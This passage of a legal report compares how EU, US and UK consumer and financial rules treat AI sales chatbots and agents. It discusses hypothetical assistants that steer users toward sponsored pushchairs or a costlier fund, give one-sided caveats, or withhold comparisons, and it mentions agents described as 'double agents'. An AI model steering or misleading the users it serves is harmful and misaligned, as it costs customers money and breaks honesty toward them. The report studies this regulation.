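These rules protect people from purchases they never authorized. They do much less when an agent proposes a poor option, because a tired user may approve it as readily as any other default. The legal scholar Christoph Busch uses the term "double agents" for agents that would serve someone besides their user. *Paper Calls for Digital Fairness Act to Regulate Agentic AI* (Tamim, 2025) reports that he argued for covering such agents before the Commission wrote its proposal. The proposal relies on a duty to provide information to prevent them. But disclosure has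 worked poorly with human advisers, and the duty of loyalty that Owens and Law propose would demand more.

The pushchair assistant probably falls outside these articles, because it sells on the shop's behalf and the parent places the order. Article 10 would be the main rule that applies to it.

### Enforcement and the argument over the proposal

Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026) explains that the Commission can currently only coordinate consumer cases between national authorities. Under the proposals, it could investigate large cross-border cases itself and fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. These powers are the main reason for replacing a directive with a regulation, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, because the Commission can enforce only rules that apply directly. National authorities would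 keep their own fines in coordinated cross-border cases, with a maximum of at least 4 percent of turnover in the countries concerned. The Commission is unlikely to investigate a single pushchair shop, but it might investigate a company that supplies the same sales assistant to thousands of shops, provided the law treats that company as a trader.

The Commission estimates that the measures could save consumers up to €13.7 billion a year. Domínguez de Olazábal points out that this figure includes the value of lost time. BEUC supports the proposal. Critics quoted in The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026) accused the Commission of choosing to "bow to the tech bros".

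Domínguez de Olazábal's main objection concerns Article 17, which covers features that encourage compulsive use, including certain interactions with AI. Companies would have to let users switch these features off. The Commission considered requiring them to be off by default, but rejected the idea partly to avoid disrupting business models. In its consultation, 58 percent of the respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted the features to be opt-in. Research on defaults supports Domínguez de Olazábal's fear that companies will make the choices tedious and users will blame the law, as with cookie banners.

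Technology companies argue that the EU already has enough rules. *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* (Goutbeek, 2025) reports that Apple, Google and TikTok told the Commission in 2025 that existing law covers these harms. After the Digital Fairness Act proposal appeared, the Computer & Communications Industry Association objected that it overlaps with existing EU rules (Peters, 2026, *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules*). DIGITALEUROPE blamed uneven enforcement and asked for more enforcement instead of new duties.

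Domínguez de Olazábal partly agrees with them. Existing law often does prohibit deceptive design, but authorities have to prove unfairness through a complex assessment each time, and the practices have spread anyway. A blacklist removes most of that work for a practice like a fake low-stock notice. If a chatbot says only true things, authorities would still have to make the complex assessment under Article 10, and they would still need the company's records to do so.

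## What do American and British law forbid?

Neither the United States nor Britain has a general law on sales chatbots. Regulators in both countries rely on broad bans on misleading customers, with stricter rules for financial firms. These rules differ in what a regulator has to prove, so they can treat the pushchair assistant quite differently from a bank's fund chatbot.

### Deception and unfairness in the United States

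Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer-protection agency, enforces it. Under the FTC's policy statement on deception (1983), a claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer who is acting reasonably and if it is material, which means likely to affect what the consumer chooses. The agency doesn't have to show that anyone was actually deceived.

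If the pushchair shop sold to Americans, the manufacturer's hidden payment would again be the hardest thing for it to defend. The FTC's *Enforcement Policy Statement on Deceptively Formatted Advertisements* (2015) concludes that people expect a search engine to rank results by relevance, so failing to disclose clearly that someone paid for a result is deceptive. The parent's request resembles a search, but the parent typed it into a shop's website, where people expect to be sold something. The FTC might therefore need a survey to show that people still expect the assistant to recommend whatever suits them best.

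The one-sided caveats are harder to judge. The FTC considers "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately", so a set of true sentences can be deceptive as a whole. But not every omission is deceptive, even if the missing information would have helped. The agency also generally ignores obvious exaggeration and honest opinions. The assistant could not rely on that defence if it called the €289 pushchair the best choice for this family. An opinion can be deceptive if it misrepresents its basis, and this one would be based partly on a payment.

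A "Sponsored" tag would remove much of the legal risk, but perhaps not all of it. In 1967 the FTC warned that an advertisement can copy a news article so exactly that the word "advertisement" above it becomes "meaningless". The same argument could apply to a chatbot's sponsored recommendation, which looks very much like honest advice. The e-book experiment would support this argument, because labels left most of the persuasive effect intact.

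Unfairness is harder to prove. The FTC (1980) requires a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably have avoided and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Congress later wrote this test into law. A small loss can be substantial if many people suffer it, so the FTC could add up many parents' overpayments. But those parents could have read independent reviews or bought a rival pushchair from the same shop. Showing a purchase button to a tired parent is also unlikely to count as unfair pressure, because the FTC's examples are much more extreme, such as selling fake cures to seriously ill cancer patients.

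Even if the FTC won, the shop might pay little. The agency generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5, and in 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that it could not use its usual method of getting refunds for customers. It can obtain an order against the practice, and the shop can be fined if it disobeys.

### Amazon Prime

The FTC can get much more money when a company breaks a more specific law than Section 5. In June 2023 it sued Amazon for using dark patterns to enrol people in its Prime subscription service and obstruct cancellation. The case relied on both Section 5 and the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, according to Goodwin's *FTC Settles with Amazon Over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025). That act requires businesses that sell automatically renewing subscriptions online to disclose the terms before taking billing details,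 get informed consent and offer a simple way to cancel.

A week before Amazon settled, the judge ruled that it had violated at least one part of the act by taking billing details before it disclosed all the terms (JURIST, *FTC settles Amazon Prime deceptive practices suit for $2.5B*, 2025). The company settled on 25 September 2025, the second day of a jury trial that was expected to last 30 days (Alston & Bird, 2025). It agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds to about 35 million customers, at up to $51 each (Fortune, 2025). It did not admit wrongdoing.

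The settlement is a strong warning to companies that sell subscriptions, including through a chatbot. If a customer's "yes" to an assistant's offer of "free delivery" started a paid subscription, the operator would have to meet the same three requirements. But the case ended without a verdict on whether Amazon's page designs were manipulative, and the act doesn't apply to a one-off purchase such as a pushchair. In July 2025, a federal appeals court also struck down a broader FTC rule on cancelling subscriptions.

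### The FTC's proposal on steering by AI

Most of the FTC's AI cases have concerned companies that exaggerated what their AI could do. Sayyed (2026) lists actions against DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", and against IntelliVision, Evolv Technologies and Workado. Earlier FTC advice was more relevant to sales assistants. Fenwick's *FTC Outlines Five Don'ts for AI Chatbots* summarizes it as a warning not to insert ads into a chat without making clear that they are paid content.

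On 1 July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement under which companies are likely to deceive users if they steer an AI system toward objectives that users don't expect and fail to disclose this adequately (Reed Smith, *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*, 2026). The agency reasons that AI companies have promised the most accurate answers they can produce. It adds that more than 90 percent of the time, people accept AI outputs without checking them (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation*, 2026).

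The proposal is mainly about political bias. The FTC's (2026) press release mentions only "ideological" objectives, although the statement itself lists profit among the possible motives for steering. The argument is strongest against a general-purpose chatbot that secretly favours sponsors, because its maker advertises it as a source of good answers. It is weaker against a shop that offers help with choosing a pushchair, because the shop promises less.

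The proposal also excludes errors that result from technical limits. An ordinary model that favours expensive brands because of its training data would probably be exempt, since nobody decided to steer users towards them. Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC Takes Aim at AI Accuracy* (2026) notes that this leniency departs from earlier federal guidance on chatbots in consumer finance.

A company could comply by disclosing the steering, but could not hide the disclosure in its terms of service. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026), the notice must be more prominent and persistent the further the company's design departs from what users expect. The firm also points out that a policy statement creates no new legal duties. The public comment period closed on 31 July, and the statement was still a proposal at the end of August.

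Critics see it as overreach. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) compares it with the FTC's 1978 plan to limit television advertising of sugary food to children, after which Congress cut back the agency's powers. Representative Magaziner's *AI Advertising Disclosure Act* (2026), a bill drafted in August, is more targeted. It would require AI tools to disclose sponsored content in their responses, but it is not law.

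### What the states add

Several states have narrower laws that already apply to chatbots or to the data behind them.

| State law | What it requires | The pushchair assistant |
|---|---|---|
| California, bots (since 2019) | No use of a bot to deceive people about its artificial identity in order to sell something | Complies if it identifies itself as AI |
| Utah, generative AI (since 2024) | A business must disclose that its chatbot is AI if the customer clearly asks | Complies if it answers truthfully |
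| Maine, chatbots (since 2025) | No misleading a reasonable consumer into thinking a sales chatbot is human | Complies if it identifies itself as AI |
| California, privacy (since 2023) | Consent to the use of personal data is invalid if obtained through dark patterns | Matters for the stored due date, but not for the sale |
| New York, algorithmic pricing (since November 2025) | A notice when an algorithm sets a price using the customer's personal data | Doesn't apply, because everyone pays €289 |

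None of these laws deals with which product the chatbot recommends, or why. A parent who knows that the assistant is an AI still doesn't know who is paying the shop. Neither the New York law nor the proposed EU rule on personalized prices covers steering shoppers toward a more expensive product.

The states' general bans on deceptive practices are therefore more useful here. Many allow customers to sue, which the FTC Act does not.

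The federal government is also challenging some state laws on AI. In April 2026 the Justice Department joined a lawsuit over Colorado's AI law, according to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026). In its proposal, the FTC argues that federal law overrides any state law requiring companies to deceive users. That argument poses little threat to laws that require chatbots to identify themselves, because those laws make deception less likely.

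### Investment advice in the United States

The FTC Act exempts banks, but the Federal Reserve applies the same tests for deception and unfairness to the banks it supervises. When the product is an investment fund, the rules of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) matter more.

Since June 2020, the SEC's Regulation Best Interest has applied to brokers who recommend investments to ordinary customers. A broker must act in the customer's best interest when it makes a recommendation, without putting its own interest first. It must disclose the important facts about its conflicts of interest, manage those conflicts, take reasonable care over the recommendation and maintain procedures for complying. Investment advisers, who typically charge for advice itself, owe a fiduciary duty, which resembles the duty of loyalty that Owens and Law want for shopping agents.

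A broker would have a serious problem under this regulation if its chatbot promoted the worse fund in the index-fund experiment. The SEC has explained that a broker may not recommend the more expensive of two otherwise identical securities. In the experiment, which fund was cheaper depended on how much the customer invested, so the broker would have to calculate the costs for each customer. Disclosing that the broker earns more from one fund would not excuse a careless recommendation.

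But the regulation applies only to recommendations. Regulators ask whether a message is a "call to action" that would reasonably influence someone to trade, and the more a message is tailored to one customer, the more likely it is to count as a recommendation. "Fund B suits you" clearly does. A chatbot that only describes both funds, dwells on one fund's fees and asks whether the customer is ready to invest is harder to classify.

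In July 2023 the SEC proposed a rule that would have covered such cases. It would have applied to technology that predicts or guides investors' behaviour in any interaction with them, whether or not the firm recommended anything. Firms would have had to identify conflicts that put their interests ahead of investors' and eliminate or neutralize the effect. Disclosure alone would not have been enough, and the experiments on disclosure support that choice. The financial industry objected that the definition of the technology was broad enough to cover ordinary spreadsheets. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025.

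It is also unclear whether a general-purpose chatbot makes its provider an investment adviser. The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 covers anyone in the business of advising others about securities for compensation. It excludes publishers of general newspapers and financial publications, and in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985) the Supreme Court applied that exclusion to a newsletter that gave all its readers the same advice.

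A chatbot that names a fund after a user gives their age, savings and plans is offering much more personal advice than a newsletter does. The provider may also earn money from subscriptions or advertising. It could argue that it sells a general writing and research tool, doesn't present itself as an adviser, and discusses funds only when users ask. The case for treating the provider as an adviser is stronger if it markets the chatbot for investing or connects it to users' brokerage accounts.

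### Unfair practices in the United Kingdom

Britain's main rules are in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, whose provisions on unfair practices took effect in April 2025. They replaced regulations based on the EU's 2005 directive but kept the directive's main tests for misleading and aggressive practices, so the hidden payment would probably violate British law too.

The exhausted parent has a better argument in Britain than under the EU directive. Under the act, consumers can be vulnerable because of "the circumstances they are in", as well as their age, health or credulity. If the shop could reasonably foresee that exhausted parents are particularly vulnerable to a practice, a regulator can judge the practice by its effect on an average member of that group. The regulator would still have to show that the button was misleading, aggressive or contrary to professional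 diligence, the standard of care and skill expected of an honest business.

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can now decide itself that a business has broken these rules and fine it up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover, as Ashurst's *Free agent?* (2026) explains. Previously it had to go to court. The CMA opened its first investigations under the new powers in November 2025, over hidden fees and pressure selling.

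In March 2026 the CMA published guidance on chatbots and other AI agents, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*. According to the guidance, a business is responsible for an AI agent as it would be for an employee, even if another company designed the agent. The pushchair shop would therefore probably struggle to defend itself by arguing that no member of staff had read the parent's message about exhaustion.

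In the guidance's example, a service that uses an AI agent to recommend the cheapest deals should disclose how it ranks results and any links with suppliers. It should also have someone with suitable experience review the agent's replies, and correct its prompts quickly if something goes wrong. A shop that deliberately wrote the sales target into the prompt would struggle to argue that it had taken these steps.

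The CMA's *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), published the same day, warns that an agent might not be a "faithful servant". It concludes that an agent that steers, pressures or misleads consumers in ways that harm their economic interests is likely to break the law. Taken literally, this could cover a truthful but one-sided comparison that led someone to overpay. But this is the CMA's reading of the act, and a court could disagree. The CMA says that it, the financial regulator and two others issued a joint statement on 30 October on how existing rules apply to personal AI agents.

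### The Consumer Duty and the worse fund

British financial firms must also comply with the Consumer Duty, which the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) introduced in July 2023 and extended to older products a year later. A firm "must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers". It must act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm, and help customers pursue their financial objectives. More detailed rules cover the design of products, their price and value, customers' understanding and the support they get.

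Suppose a British bank used the chatbot from the index-fund experiment to promote the worse fund. In the experiment, about two thirds of investors chose the worse fund when the chatbot promoted it, far more than without advice. The bank would know both funds' fees and each customer's payments, so the harm would be foreseeable. Instructing the chatbot to refuse when a customer asks to see all the possible payouts would conflict with the duty to support understanding, and all of this would be hard to reconcile with good faith.

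The bank could reply that the customers chose freely, that the loss was only about 2 percent and that both funds were reasonable products. The Duty does leave customers responsible for their decisions, and a fall in the stock market would not put the bank in breach. But customers can take responsibility only if the bank gives them what they need to decide, and here it withheld the one comparison that mattered.

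If the chatbot recommends a fund as suitable for a particular customer, the FCA's rules on personal advice apply as well. Since April 2026, authorized firms have also been able to offer "targeted support", which means suggesting options designed for groups of customers in similar situations. The Duty covers targeted support too, but it doesn't cover a general-purpose chatbot whose provider the FCA has not authorized. Whether such a provider needs authorization depends partly on whether the chatbot's answers count as advice on particular investments.

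The FCA can fine firms and order compensation. Customers can't sue for a breach of the Duty itself, but they can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free.

### What a regulator has to prove

| Regime | What the regulator must show | Hidden sponsor of a pushchair | Bank or broker chatbot that promotes the worse fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| US deception | A misleading impression, likely to affect a reasonable consumer's choice | Strong case | Strong if the customer expects impartial advice |
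| US unfairness | A substantial injury that people can't reasonably avoid and benefits don't outweigh | Weak | Arguable, because the losses add up |
| Regulation Best Interest | A recommendation made without reasonable care or in the broker's own interest | Doesn't apply | Strong if the chatbot makes a recommendation |
| UK 2024 Act | An unfair practice, usually one likely to change the average consumer's decision | Strong | Strong |
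| UK Consumer Duty | A failure to take reasonable steps toward good outcomes | Doesn't apply | Strong |

None of these regimes requires proof that a particular customer would have chosen differently. Experiments that compare steered and unsteered customers can show that steering is likely to change decisions, but they are less useful for proving deception. For that, the FTC would need evidence of what customers believed about the assistant, such as whether they thought anyone had paid for its recommendations.

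The differences matter most when there is no sponsor. Suppose the shop tells its assistant to favour whichever pushchair earns it the highest profit. The shop has no outside payment to disclose, and customers already know that shops want to make money. If every statement is true, the FTC would have to argue that the overall impression was misleading, and the CMA would have to rely on its broad view of harmful steering. A bank that favoured its own most profitable investment funds in this way would still have to answer for the results under the Consumer Duty.

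The Duty also requires a bank to look for the evidence itself. The bank must monitor the outcomes its customers get, including whether some groups do worse than others, and be able to show the FCA what it found. It should therefore see from its records that customers who used the chatbot were choosing the worse fund more often. The pushchair shop has no comparable duty to check whether customers who use its assistant overpay.
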